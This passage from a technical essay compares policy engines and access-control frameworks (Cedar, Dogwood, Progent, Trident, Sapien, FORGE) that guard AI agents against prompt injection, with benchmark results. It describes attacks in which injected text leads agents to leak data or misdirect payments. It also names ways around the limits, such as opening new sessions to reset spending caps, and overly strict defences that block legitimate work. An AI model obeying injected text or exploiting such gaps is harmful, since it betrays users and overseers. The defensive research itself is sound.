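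Denying on every error also means that adding a permit could reduce access, because a new permit that returns an error would block calls that were previously allowed. A gateway can avoid this by denying on error only when the failed rule is a forbid, which seems the best default for an agent that can spend money or delete data. An application that runs the Cedar engine itself can do this because Cedar's response identifies each failed rule.

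### What the schema validator rules out

Cedar's validator checks rules against a schema to catch faults before the rules run. The schema lists the types of principal and resource, the actions, and the attributes that each request may contain. For agents, AWS generates the schema from the descriptions of the MCP tools.

According to Cutler and colleagues, the validator goes through the actions in the schema one at a time and works out which types of principal, resource and context can accompany each. It then checks the rule against every combination. It rejects an expression that reads an optional attribute unless an earlier `has` check guarantees that the attribute is present. If the schema marks `order_age_days` as optional, the validator therefore rejects the original F1 and accepts the repaired version. It also ignores parts of a rule that can never run for a given action, which prevents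 many false alarms.

The validator also catches misspelt names. Cedar's documentation gives the example of a rule that refers to `Uzer` instead of `User`. Without a schema, Cedar can't detect the mistake because both names are well-formed, and the rule never matches.

Cutler and colleagues proved in Lean that a validated rule evaluates to a value rather than an error. The theorem has four conditions:

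1. The rule passes the type check for the action in the request.
2. The request has the form that the schema prescribes for that action.
3. The stored data about users, groups and resources also conforms to the schema.
4. Every entity that the rule or the request refers to exists in that data.

The conditions about data are the most likely to fail in practice. If the schema marks `order_age_days` as required but the gateway accepts a call without it, the request doesn't conform and the theorem no longer applies. The gateway should therefore reject malformed arguments before it queries the engine. The last condition matters because Cedar returns an error when a rule reads an attribute of an entity that is missing from the data. The designers considered returning null instead, but rejected this because null values have caused so many bugs in other languages.

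The theorem also covers only errors, not gaps in a rule. The middle version in the table above passes the validator even though it allows a refund when the age is missing. The proofs were still useful to Cedar's developers. Cutler and colleagues found several bugs while working on them, and random testing against the Lean model uncovered nearly two dozen more.

### Checking every possible request

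Tests cover only the requests that somebody thinks of. Cedar can translate rules into logical formulas and pass them to a solver, a program that determines whether any combination of values makes a formula true. The solver covers all possible requests without trying each one.

AWS works through a rule for bulk discounts. The old rule permits a discount on orders of at least 50 units, unless the order contains a limited-edition product. An administrator changes the exception so that it applies only when the order contains a limited-edition product and also exceeds 200 units. The extra condition looks like a restriction. To find out whether the new rules allow anything that the old ones did not, write q for the quantity and L for "the order contains a limited-edition product":

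```
old:  q ≥ 50  and  not L
new:  q ≥ 50  and  not (L and q > 200)

new and not old:  L  and  50 ≤ q ≤ 200
old and not new:  impossible
```

The third line describes the requests that the edit newly allows, such as an order for 73 limited-edition units. The last line shows that the edit denies no request that was previously allowed, so AWS's tool reports the new set as "more permissive" for discounts. It reports the unchanged refund rule as "equivalent".

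Cutler and colleagues proved that this kind of comparison is sound and complete for rules that pass the type check. Soundness means that if the solver finds no difference, none exists. Completeness means that any difference it finds corresponds to a request that could occur. The problem is decidable, so in principle the solver can always reach an answer.

Group membership made completeness difficult. Without constraints on group membership, a solver might produce a case in which team A belongs to team B and team B belongs to team A, which Cedar does not allow. Adding a general law against such loops would make the problem undecidable. A rule can refer to only a limited number of entities, so Cedar's translator adds the law for those entities alone.

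In 2024 Cutler and colleagues took three example applications, including models of Google Drive and GitHub permissions, and split rules that listed several actions into one rule per action. They also tested a faulty version of each rewrite, in which a listed action had a sub-action that the new rules missed. Translating and solving a comparison of the old and new rules took 75.1 milliseconds on average, with medians from about 45 to 134 milliseconds, which is fast enough to check every edit. The example policies were small, however, so the result doesn't show how the method performs on thousands of rules.

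Few other engines support this kind of analysis. Cutler and colleagues expect a comparable tool for Rego to be difficult to build, because Rego belongs to a family of languages in which no general method can decide whether two programs are equivalent. They think such analysis is possible for Zanzibar, but it did not exist when they wrote. Even Dogwood supports only part of the analysis when a rule depends on an agent's earlier calls.

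The 2024 proofs of soundness and completeness were done on paper, and Lean versions were in progress. AWS has since released an open-source command-line program for comparing policies, and AgentCore analyses the full set of rules when a customer attaches them to a gateway. If it finds a logical error, such as conflicting rules, it rejects the change and describes the problem.

AgentCore also lets an administrator describe rules in plain English. A language model translates them into Cedar, the validator checks the names and types, and the solver looks for rules that can never apply or that always apply. In one of AWS's examples, a permit requires a customer to be both gold and platinum, so it can never apply. Someone probably wrote "and" instead of "or". In another, a permit applies when the quantity is at least 100 or below 100, so it covers every order.

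A comparison is valid only for the two sets of rules compared, so each edit needs a new comparison. Gheorghiu (2026), in *Verification of Robust Properties for Access Control Policies*, addresses this by looking for properties that a policy will keep however people later extend it. Cedar's forbids provide one such property. As long as F1 stays in place and evaluates without error, no added rule can allow a refund on an order that the request shows to be over 90 days old. A permit does not guarantee that refunds will remain possible, because a later forbid can block them.

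### Whether the rule matches the intention

All these tools compare one formal statement with another, but they can't determine whether either one matches what the organisation wants. For example, AWS's introduction to Cedar policies states a requirement that refunds be "limited to $500 or less", then gives a rule that permits refunds when the amount is less than 500. The engine will therefore refuse a refund of exactly $500. The rule can pass validation, and a check for rules that apply to no requests or to all of them wouldn't flag it, because it can apply to some requests and not others.

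Larger mistakes can also pass. *Avoiding the cracks* includes a permit meant to let owners access their files unless a file is restricted. Because a pair of brackets is missing, Cedar applies the restriction only to non-owners, who don't get access under this rule anyway, so owners can open restricted files. Comparing this rule with an earlier version would reveal the problem only if the earlier version was right. If both contain the mistake, the solver correctly reports that they are equivalent.

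An administrator can do better by writing the requirement as a separate rule and asking the solver to compare the two. For the refund limit, the solver would find the difference at $500. But someone who misunderstands the requirement may make the same mistake in both rules. Fisler and Krishnamurthi (2009), in *Escape From the Matrix*, pointed out that researchers had done little work on how people state access requirements compared with their work on policy languages and analysis. An administrator can check for misunderstandings by having the solver produce requests close to each limit, such as refunds of $499, $500 and $501, and asking the person who set the limit which ones the agent should be able to make.

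## Writing narrow permits and counting the work they block

Asking about refunds of $499, $500 and $501 settles where one limit lies, but not how many limits a permit should have. Under default deny, a permit that is too wide protects little, and one that is too narrow makes the agent fail its task. Suppose Alice is handling a complaint from customer C-381. Her administrator could write the refund permit in three ways, shown here in simplified Cedar:

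```
// by tool
permit (principal == User::"alice",
        action == Action::"issue_refund", resource);

// by tool and amount
permit (principal == User::"alice",
        action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when { context.amount < 500 };

// by tool, amount and customer
permit (principal == User::"alice",
        action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when { context.amount < 500 && context.customer == "C-381" };
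```

The model writes the order number, so the gateway looks up who placed the order and fills in `customer` itself. The permits then give these decisions:

| Refund | By tool | By tool and amount | By tool, amount and customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $450 to C-381 | allow | allow | allow |
| $45,000 to C-381 | allow | deny | deny |
| $450 to C-902 | allow | allow | deny |

The narrowest permit blocks the refund to C-902 whether or not it is legitimate. The refund could be an attack, if it came from an instruction hidden in the complaint, or it could be legitimate, if C-902 bought the same faulty kettle and Alice told the agent to refund everyone affected.

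That permit is also useless once Alice moves on to the next complaint. One permit could cover every complaint if the support system supplied the open case's customer as a trusted fact and the rule compared it with the customer in the agent's request. This works only for limits that somebody can foresee. With a request such as "deal with whatever is in this email", nobody knows in advance which tools and arguments the task will need.

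### Progent: rules for one task at a time

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework in which a language model writes the rules for each task. Each rule names one tool, allows or forbids it, and can set conditions on its arguments. These can compare numbers, test whether a value is on a list, or match text against a pattern. Forbid rules take effect first, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows, so its decisions follow the same logic as Cedar's.

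Each rule also specifies what happens after a blocked call. Progent can stop the agent, ask the user, or return an error message. In the experiments, it returned a message that gave the reason for the block, repeated the user's task, and told the agent to try other tools or arguments. A blocked injection then uses up one step instead of ending the task. AgentCore prevents some blocked calls because, according to AWS, its gateway identifies the tools that the rules would always deny and leaves them off the list given to the model.

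In Progent's main example, a user asks the agent to do whatever a certain to-do email asks for. The rules change as the agent learns more:

1. From the request alone, the rule-writing model allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes rules that allow the agent to read email, look up Slack details and post a message.
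3. The lookup returns the user's Slack name. The model narrows the posting rule to that recipient.
4. One of the recent messages contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. No rule allows `send_email`, so Progent blocks the call, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

The hidden instruction could also persuade the rule-writing model to allow `send_email`. Progent therefore uses a solver to check whether each proposed change would allow any call that the old rules did not. If so, the change needs approval; otherwise Progent applies it. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls cannot grow, a property that Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement. In their AgentDojo tests, only 6% of changes needed approval. The approver can be a person or an automatic setting, but a setting that accepts every change lets the set of allowed calls grow unchecked.

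An organisation can also write rules by hand that apply to every task and take priority over the model's, so the model's rules can't restore a call that a hand-written rule forbids. When no hand-written rule covers a call, Shi and colleagues' algorithm applies the model's rules, which may allow it. The combined rules can therefore allow a call that the hand-written rules alone would not, although Shi and colleagues claim this never happens. An administrator who wants a true upper limit has to explicitly forbid everything outside it.

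### Progent's results

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks that plant instructions in the data an agent reads. AgentDojo covers banking, Slack, travel and office work, and Agent Security Bench (ASB) has ten scenarios. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which also wrote the rules. Unless otherwise noted in the table, the system accepted every change that widened the rules, to imitate a careless user.

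| Benchmark and setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| AgentDojo, no defence | 39.9% |
| AgentDojo, first set of rules, never updated | 2.5% |
| AgentDojo, rules updated during the task | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo, a careful person reviews the rules | 0% |
| ASB, no defence | 70.3% |
| ASB, rules written by the model | 3.9% |
| ASB, rules written by hand | 0% |

Most of the protection on AgentDojo came from the first set of rules, which the model wrote before it had read anything an attacker could control. Most attacks that still worked on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the tools the task needed. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told the tools apart without knowing which ones to trust.

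Progent was also tested with different models running the agent. With Claude Sonnet 4, 6.8% of attacks succeeded without a defence and 0.5% succeeded with Progent. Across the experiments, agents completed about as many ordinary tasks with Progent as without it.

The careful reviewer in these results never granted unrestricted use of a sensitive tool such as `send_money` and always refused a malicious address, which is more than many real users would manage. Shi and colleagues also removed two attacks that steer the agent towards a different but genuine hotel. The task's permits allow a call to book that hotel, so no rule of this kind would stop it.

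### Trident: a ceiling for the agent and another for the user

Progent's model updates the rules after reading text that an attacker may have written. *Trident* (2026) proposes keeping such text from the rule-writing model by giving it only the user's request, the tool descriptions and a root policy. An administrator writes the root policy before deployment, and it applies to every task.

In the paper's example, a user's manager forwards an email from a caterer, and the user asks the agent to follow the email's instructions and pay the invoice. The root policy allows payments of up to $5,000 to any of three vendors on file. The model uses the user's request to write a narrower "task ceiling" that allows one payment, plus replies to the manager and one vendor contact. It also writes a task policy, which lists what the agent may do at the moment. At first, the task policy allows no payments,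 because nobody has yet established which vendor sent the invoice.

The administrator has prepared a template for that gap, which permits one payment of up to $5,000 to an account taken from a vendor's record. When the agent looks up the caterer in the company's records, ordinary code copies the account number into the template and activates the template. If the email includes "our bank details have changed", a payment to the new account fails because that account number came from the email.

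Before the task starts, a solver checks that the three sets of allowed calls fit inside one another:

```
task policy  ⊆  task ceiling  ⊆  root policy
```

The user can approve a particular call that exceeds the ceiling, such as a second payment to the caterer for a damage fee, but can't approve a call that the root policy doesn't allow.

Trident also keeps the email away from the model that plans the agent's actions. A third model, which has no tools, reads the email and answers closed questions about it, such as which of the three vendors sent it. An answer with n possible values carries log₂ n bits, and feedback on whether a call succeeded can add another bit. If the administrator caps the total at b bits, an attacker can choose among at most 2^b courses of action. The paper proves this bound in Lean, but the bound is loose. The median run on the paper's benchmark used at least 19 bits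 for answers and 5 for feedback, and 24 bits allow almost 17 million courses of action. The main experiments set the caps too high to have any effect, so their results come from the rules, hiding text from the planning model, and the user's approvals.

*Trident* gives exact completion figures for Progent as well as for its own system. The AgentDojo results below show tasks completed when there was no attack, and attacks that succeeded when the user approved every request:

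| Model | Completed: no defence | Progent | Trident | Attacks: no defence | Progent | Trident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% | 76.3% | 68.0% | 34.1% | 4.6% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.6% | 83.5% | 79.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 68.0% | 69.1% | 69.1% | 32.8% | 4.4% | 0.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 92.8% | 85.6% | 88.7% | 16.2% | 2.2% | 0.0% |

With GPT-4.1, Progent reduced the share of work completed by about 6 percentage points and Trident by about 14. Sonnet 4.5 resisted every attack without help, so both defences reduced its completed work without preventing any attacks. The paper left out the newest models because they resist the attacks in these benchmarks. That makes the defences easier to compare, but it probably overstates how much they would protect a current model from the same attacks. They could make more difference against stronger attacks.

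Narrow permits can help an agent complete more tasks when it is under attack. GPT-4.1 finished 56.9% of attacked AgentDojo tasks without a defence and 64.0% with either system.

In AgentDojo, the agent's plan rarely depends on the text that carries the attack. *Trident* therefore introduces ReplanInject, a set of 45 tasks, 43 of which make part of the plan depend on untrusted text. With every request approved, between 7.0% and 41.8% of attacks on Progent succeeded, depending on the model, compared with at most 4.8% on Trident. GPT-4.1 completed 20.2% of attacked tasks without a defence, 35.4% with Progent and 54.2% with Trident. The benchmark suits Trident's design, which comes from the same paper, but it exposes a real weakness in Progent, since an attacker can use injected text to request wider rules.

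It also shows how much work a very strict policy can block. CaMeL, an earlier system, fixes its plan before it reads any data and denies calls that depend on untrusted text. No attack succeeded against it, but with GPT-4.1 it completed only 7.4% of tasks when there was no attack. In 574 of its 1,215 runs with that model, it denied a call that carried nothing from the attacker.

Trident also fails tasks, mostly when the email determines which actions to take. It completed only 22.0% to 41.4% of those tasks under attack. The researchers read 48 failed runs and found that the planning model chose the wrong record, value or tool in 27 of them. Only one of the 48 failed because it needed text that Trident hides. A ReplanInject run costs $0.10 to $0.24 with Trident and $0.045 or less with an undefended agent.

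### A ceiling set by the data's owner

In many companies, the team that builds an agent doesn't own the data it uses. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) separate the rules for these two groups in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*. Whoever is responsible for a data source writes an owner policy, and the agent's builder can add an agent policy. Both are written in Cedar. Only the owner's permits can make a call eligible, and the builder's rules can only remove access.

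The system, Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE), can also allow part of a call. It can narrow a search before the query reaches the database, then drop records, remove fields or mask values in the response. An agent can therefore read a support ticket without seeing a password pasted into it. Under a plain allow-or-deny rule, the owner would have to choose between exposing the password and blocking the ticket. When OBPE refuses a call, the agent learns only that the call failed. This gives a hijacked agent less information to use than Progent's explanations do, though an honest agent presumably also gets less help finding another way to do its task.

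Millstone and colleagues tested four models on 71 tasks, using simulated versions of the workplace systems Jira and ServiceNow. They compared agents whose prompts contained six data-handling rules with agents that had the same prompts plus OBPE:

| Outcome | Prompt only | Prompt and OBPE |
|---|---|---|
| Protected data reached the agent or its answer, or a forbidden change went through | 57.6% | 0.2% |
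| Agent did the requested task | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Agent did the allowed work without a leak or forbidden change | 22.0% | 58.9% |

A language model judged the results in the last two rows, but a second judge found changes in the same direction. When Millstone and colleagues gave equal weight to task groups of different sizes, OBPE reduced security failures by 41.2 percentage points and increased safe, useful work by 21.8 points.

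Much of the 18.2-point fall in completed tasks may be work that the policy was supposed to stop. The rules called for denying ten of the 71 tasks and holding two more for an outside decision, and agents with OBPE completed none of the twelve. Those twelve are 16.9% of the tasks, so they account for most of the fall if agents without OBPE completed nearly all of them. Agents with OBPE completed 90.0% of the runs on tasks that needed no intervention, but there were only five such tasks, too few to estimate how often OBPE would disrupt ordinary work.

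The prompt rules changed what the agents said more than what data they received. Compared with a minimal prompt, the rules reduced exact disclosures in final answers from 27.5% to 3.7%, but the share of runs in which protected data reached the agent fell only from 55.1% to 52.1%.

OBPE left some gaps. In four answers, the agent gave a protected email address it had never seen, having worked it out from a person's name and the company's usual format. In another run, the agent searched on a hidden email field and used the number of matches to deduce parts of its contents. Each search was permitted, and each response correctly left the field out.

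### From plain language to policy

AgentCore uses a language model to translate standing rules that an organisation has already written, rather than to invent new rules for each task. The quality of the result depends heavily on how the rule is worded. In AWS's *Writing policies in natural language*, a request to let the user "refund-agent" process refunds below $500 becomes a permit limited by user, tool and amount. "Allow processing refunds under $500" is incomplete because it doesn't specify who may do it, and no rule can test whether an amount is "reasonable".

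AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes how the service handles a whole document of rules. The service splits compound rules into separate requirements, sets aside any the engine can't enforce, and translates the rest. It runs each translation through a validator. If the validator finds an error, the model retries with the error message, up to a fixed number of times. The user gets back each policy next to the sentence it came from, and a list of the requirements that were set aside.

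Setting unenforceable rules aside matters because a model might otherwise turn one into a valid policy that does something else. AWS's examples of such rules include a duty to act in the customer's best financial interest, which doesn't refer to any particular call, and a ban on transfers on bank holidays, which Dogwood can't enforce because it has no holiday calendar. Another is an instruction to redact a social security number, which AgentCore can't enforce because it can refuse a call but can't edit it.

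The translated rules are drafts. According to AWS's *start-policy-generation*, the service deletes them after seven days unless somebody creates policies from them. AWS's *Policy create and update* describes a strict setting in which AgentCore rejects a new policy if its analysis of the full rule set finds any problem.

These checks catch wrong names, contradictions and rules that apply to everything or nothing, but not a plausible rule with the wrong meaning. In one of AWS's examples, a $2,500 refund limit becomes `amount <= 2500`. If the refund tool takes amounts in cents, that policy blocks every refund above $25. AWS accepts that validation can't confirm what the author meant and leaves that judgement to the person who owns the document.

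### Does a model-written rule defeat the purpose?

Designers put a policy engine outside the model because models are unreliable. If a model writes the rules, the engine will consistently enforce any mistakes in them.

The mistakes are common. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, gave 375 written sets of requirements to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 and asked each model to write a Cedar policy for every set. More than 97% of the policies were valid Cedar. A solver then tested each policy against a list of checks, some for what it had to allow and others for the most it could allow. Only 33.6% of Astra's policies and 30.7% of Opus's passed every check.

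One requirement in the dataset lets finance managers make payments only during business hours. The invoice must also be approved, unless the manager is on the corporate network. A natural way to write this is to put the network exception in a separate permit that doesn't mention business hours. That permit also allows payments from the corporate network at midnight, because a request needs to match only one permit.

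The test was demanding because the models had one attempt and no feedback, and a single failed check failed the whole policy. The average policy still passed more than 70% of its checks. A $500 refund limit is much simpler than the policies tested, but passing the validator is not enough reason to put a complicated model-written policy into force.

Automated checks help a great deal if they have a correct standard to check against. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) breaks the requirements into small statements, which a reviewer approves one at a time. From these, the system calculates a floor (requests the policy must allow) and a ceiling (the most it may allow). A model then writes the policy, and a solver returns any request that breaks a limit until the policy passes. Across 200 cases with a known correct policy, the final policy was equivalent to the correct one 89.0% of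 the time, compared with 66.0% when the same model wrote the policy directly.

The reviewer's approval still matters. In AutoCedar's example, members of a band may download the band's new album. If the reviewer approves a version in which each user just has the role "band member", members of any band can download the album, and no later check will catch the mistake. The reviewer can also be a language model, as it was when Vatsa and colleagues ran this example. Using a model saves effort but brings back some of the original problem.

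A fixed ceiling limits the harm that any of the model's rules can do, so it works without anyone judging those rules. AWS likewise recommends a maximum for ordinary cloud permissions that holds even if somebody changes an agent's task-level rules. But a ceiling has to allow everything that any task needs, so it leaves plenty of room for mistakes. With every request approved, replacing Trident's hand-written root policies with generic ones lowered GPT-4.1's completion rate under attack only from 54.2% to 52.5% and raised successful attacks only from 4.1% to 5.8%. A ceiling is mainly valuable for the rare bad approval, when it can limit the loss to $5,000 paid to a known vendor instead of an unlimited sum paid to a stranger.

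The objection is therefore strongest against rules that a model writes or widens after reading untrusted text. It is weaker when the model works only from the user's request and within limits that people wrote, and weaker still for a standing rule that someone can read before it takes effect.

Human approval has to cover what remains, and its value depends on what the person sees. On ReplanInject, *Trident* also calculated results for an ideal user who rejects every request that names the attacker's target. With such a user, no attack on Trident succeeded, but 5.8% to 11.9% of attacks on Progent did, because the attacker's call ran without first triggering such a request. If Trident's user wrongly approved one in ten of these requests, at most 0.6% of attacks would succeed. Real users may do worse. Trident asked for approval about once per attacked run, and more than nine in ten of its requests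 did not show the attacker's call, so a user would get used to approving them.

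## Rules that depend on earlier calls

Even a narrow permit applies to one call at a time, and some harmful sequences contain only calls that are acceptable individually. Suppose Alice's administrator gives her agent a fourth tool, `send_email`. The agent may read a confidential supplier contract because Alice works with it, and it may email customers because answering them is her job. If a sentence hidden in a customer's complaint gets the agent to read the contract and email its terms to that customer, both calls match a permit. A rule could search the message for forbidden phrases, but a paraphrase would get past it. Removing either tool would prevent the leak, but it would also stop much of Alice's ordinary work.

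Companies want rules about sequences for three different purposes:

- **Order:** a manager approves a refund before the agent pays it.
- **Totals:** the agent pays out no more than $5,000 in a day.
- **Data flow:** nothing derived from a confidential file goes to an outsider.

The engine needs a record of earlier calls to enforce rules about order and totals. Rules about data flow are harder to enforce because the engine must also track which earlier results influenced the new call.

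### Dogwood's temporal conditions

Dogwood, the extension of Cedar that AWS released in August 2026, adds a second kind of condition. This temporal condition follows the words `when temporal` and reads events that the engine recorded earlier. AWS's *Temporal policies* gives the example of a permit for selling shares that applies only if a matching approval came within the past hour. A similar rule for refunds, using a tool called `approve_refund` that a manager answers, might look like this in simplified form:

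```
permit (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when temporal {
  formerly within 1h Action::"approve_refund"::response {
    input.order:     context.input.order,
    input.amount:    context.input.amount,
    output.approved: true
  }
};
```

The rule checks for a completed approval of the same order and amount. The model writes the approval call's arguments, but the tool sets `output.approved`, so the agent can't approve its own refund unless the tool allows it.

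As written, the rule lets one approval cover any number of identical refunds within the hour, because nothing marks the approval as used. AWS's share-selling rule has the same gap. For refunds, an administrator could close it by adding a forbid rule that counts refunds of the same order and blocks every one after the first.

InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* lists four operators for common rules:

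| Operator | What it calculates | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| `formerly` | whether a matching event happened in the window | require an approval |
| `count_within` | how many matching events happened | limit refunds per hour |
| `count_distinct_within` | how many different values occurred | limit the number of people emailed |
| `sum_within` | the total of a numeric field | cap the money paid out |

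All four are shorthand for formulas in a subset of metric first-order temporal logic, a formal language for describing events and the time between them. AgentCore's documentation also describes a `since` operator, which tests whether a condition has held ever since an earlier event.

Cedar itself never searches the history. Dogwood's interpreter does that first and puts the answer into the context of the request, where Cedar reads it like any other fact. To Cedar, the refund rule might as well be this one:

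```
permit (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when { context.approved_in_past_hour };
```

Default deny therefore still applies, and forbid rules still take precedence. The same request can now get different answers at different times, but it should always get the same answer when the history is the same.

Dogwood can cover some of the need for data-flow rules. Another example rule from AWS permits a transfer only to an account whose balance the agent looked up in the past hour. This stops a transfer to an account number the model made up, but a hijacked agent could still look up the attacker's account first, if the look-up tool returned it. An administrator could also forbid all outside email for a few hours after the agent reads a confidential file. This would block the leak of the supplier contract, but also every harmless reply Alice needed to send that afternoon.

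### Three transfers at once

Agents often send several calls in parallel, and a rule that works on calls arriving one by one can fail when they overlap. InfoQ recounts AWS's example of a $5,000 cap and three transfers of $2,000, all of which arrive before any has finished. Each transfer produces a request event at the start and a response event at the end, and the rule's author has to choose which to add up:

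| Transfer | Total of responses | Decision | Total of requests | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, $2,000 | $0 | allow | $2,000 | allow |
| Second, $2,000 | $0 | allow | $4,000 | allow |
| Third, $2,000 | $0 | allow | $6,000 | deny |

If the rule adds up responses, $6,000 leaves the account. If it adds up requests, the total includes the transfer being evaluated, because AgentCore counts the current request whenever a rule refers to the same action. AgentCore also has to put simultaneous requests in order, and it publishes the nanosecond timestamp it used to do so.

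Adding up requests can make the engine too strict, which is a better error for a spending limit than being too lenient. If the bank rejects one of the first two transfers, its $2,000 still counts towards the cap, so the engine may refuse a payment that the company could afford.

Approval rules should instead look for responses, as the refund rule above does, because a request for approval doesn't show that approval was given. If the agent sends the approval call and the refund at the same time, the engine will deny the refund because the approval isn't in the log yet. AWS advises developers to wait for the first response before sending a call that depends on it.

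AgentCore keeps a separate history for each session, and the caller supplies the session ID. AWS warns that a new session starts a new count. An agent that can choose its own session ID can therefore pay out $5,000, open another session and pay out $5,000 more. Adding or updating a temporal rule also resets the count, because AgentCore then ends the open sessions and their replacements start with empty histories.

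"In a day" is also approximate, because AgentCore's longest window is 24 hours, counted back from the current request. Calendar-based windows are planned for Dogwood but not yet available. A company that needs a firm daily limit on all of Alice's refunds should keep the total in the refund service and use the session limit as extra protection against a runaway agent.

### Sapien: a pattern for the whole task

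A Dogwood policy is a collection of separate statements about the past. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, instead describe a whole task as one pattern that the sequence of calls must fit. They start from regular expressions, which programmers use to search text, and apply them to tool calls instead of letters. A pattern can put calls in order, offer a choice between them, allow repetition, or let the steps of two subtasks interleave. The engine allows a call only if the calls so far, including the new one, could begin a sequence that fits the pattern. It refuses any other call, so default deny is part of the design.

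A language model writes the pattern before the agent starts work, using only the user's request and the tool descriptions. One of the paper's examples is a request to refund the person who sent the user money last week. In shorthand, the policy is:

```
list_transactions, saved as T
then
send_money, where the recipient and amount match
            a payment received last week in T
```

The model writes this policy before the recipient is known. A rule for `send_money` alone would have to allow any recipient, or be rewritten during the task as Progent's rules are. Sapien saves the result of the first call and runs a small Python function to check the second call against it. The approach depends on the request being specific. If two people sent money last week, the policy allows a refund to either.

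The engine turns the pattern into an automaton, which is a set of states with permitted moves between them, and tracks the agent's progress through it. That progress can be ambiguous. For example, if the task is to forward Acme's invoice to the accounts department and answer a question from Bob, both subtasks begin with an inbox search, so the first search could belong to either. The engine keeps both interpretations, each with its own saved results. After the agent has searched for Bob and for Acme, the results are matched to the correct subtasks in one interpretation and swapped in the other. When the agent forwards a message, the engine checks that it is an Acme invoice. This check passes under only one interpretation, so the engine drops the other. The agent's reply must then match the search result for Bob.

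The model can't always specify the rules fully in advance. When the user asks the agent to do whatever is on a to-do list, the model leaves a gap in the pattern and fills it after the agent fetches the list, so anyone who can edit the list can influence the rules. When a condition depends on meaning, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document, the policy can use a language model to answer a yes-or-no question. An attacker might fool that model, but a false "yes" removes only that one restriction, and the limits on tools, order and recipients still apply.

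Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien on AgentDojo's 97 tasks and on Toolathlon, a set of 108 longer tasks with more than 600 tools. Their security test is stricter than the usual one. They assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent and worked out whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that reached the attacker's goal. A model's own resistance to injected text earns no credit, so the results can't be compared directly with the success rates reported for Progent and Trident. The comparison here is with a list of allowed tools that a model wrote for each task:

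| Attacks that the policy ruled out | List of allowed tools | Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, range over four models | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, 20 tasks, range over four models | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |
| Toolathlon, all tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.4% | 64.6% |

Toolathlon is harder to defend because Tiffany and colleagues wrote attacks that use the same tools and data as the task. On the full set, Sapien still left about a third of them possible. More than four in five of the remaining attacks, on both benchmarks, depended on the meaning of the content. One attack goal in the test was to change a candidate's rejection into a strong recommendation in a summary of interview feedback. The task already requires the agent to write that file, and checks on tool names or file paths cannot distinguish an honest summary from a false one.

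Agents completed slightly fewer ordinary tasks with Sapien than with no policy. They completed between one and five fewer of the 97 AgentDojo tasks, and on the 20-task Toolathlon subset they succeeded in 43 of 80 runs instead of 45. Most failures came from the policy-writing model's guesses about data it hadn't been given. For example, one policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel", but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury".

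How well agents recovered from a refusal depended on the task. On Toolathlon, agents resolved 84% of blocked actions within one retry. On AgentDojo, Sapien blocked 54 calls in 388 runs, and agents followed 17 of those with an allowed call. The blocked call there was usually the payment or update that the user had asked for, and the agent had no other way to do it.

Sapien's main drawback is the delay it adds. A check without a language model takes less than a millisecond, but writing the policy took an average of 148 seconds per Toolathlon task with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The whole task took 679 seconds, compared with 548 without a policy. AgentDojo's short tasks slowed down proportionally more, taking 66 to 144 seconds depending on the model, compared with 12 to 62 without a policy. Few people would wait an extra minute for a single refund, but the delay matters much less for a job that runs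 unattended.

### FORGE: where the data came from

Sapien can match a payment to a record, but it doesn't trace a secret through the text that a model writes. FORGE, a system first published in February 2026, does. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe how it builds a graph whose nodes are messages, tool calls and tool results. An edge leads from each event to any later event that it may have influenced. Administrators write rules about this graph in Datalog, a logic language that can follow a chain of any length. A rule against leaking the supplier contract could read, in shorthand:

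```
secret(e)   if  e is the contents of a confidential file
secret(e)   if  e depends on f,  and  secret(f)
deny(a)     if  a is an email to an outsider,  and  secret(a)
```

When Alice's agent opens the contract, the first line marks the result as secret. The model's next message depends on that result, and the call to `send_email` depends on the message, so the second line marks both as secret and the third blocks the email. Paraphrasing the contract doesn't remove the label, because the label follows dependencies between steps. If the agent hands its summary to another agent, which then tries to send it, the label passes to that agent's call too.

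The weakness is that nobody can observe which parts of its input a model used. FORGE therefore treats each message from a model as dependent on the whole conversation that model received. Once the contract is in that conversation, every later email counts as secret, even one that only confirms a delivery date. The paper's own, narrower rule blocks an outside email only if it depends on both untrusted input and a secret. This allows more legitimate email, but it also allows the agent to leak a secret by mistake when no attacker's text is involved.

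SEAgent, another research system, likewise applies its rules to the paths along which information flows between agents and tools.

Palumbo and colleagues measured the effect of this caution on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent. In every configuration below, the software repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which is a simple defence of its own:

| Added defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
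|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| List of allowed tools | 73.4% | 3.1% |
| FORGE, strict information-flow rules | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| FORGE, rules about each argument's origin | 62.5% | 0.9% |

The strict rules come from an earlier system called FIDES and block any consequential call once untrusted content is in the conversation. They would be close to unusable for an agent that mostly reads customers' complaints. The less strict rules check whether the user asked for the action and whether its target came from an acceptable source. With these rules, the agent completes nearly twice as much work with almost the same protection, but its completion rate is still 21 percentage points lower than with no added defence.

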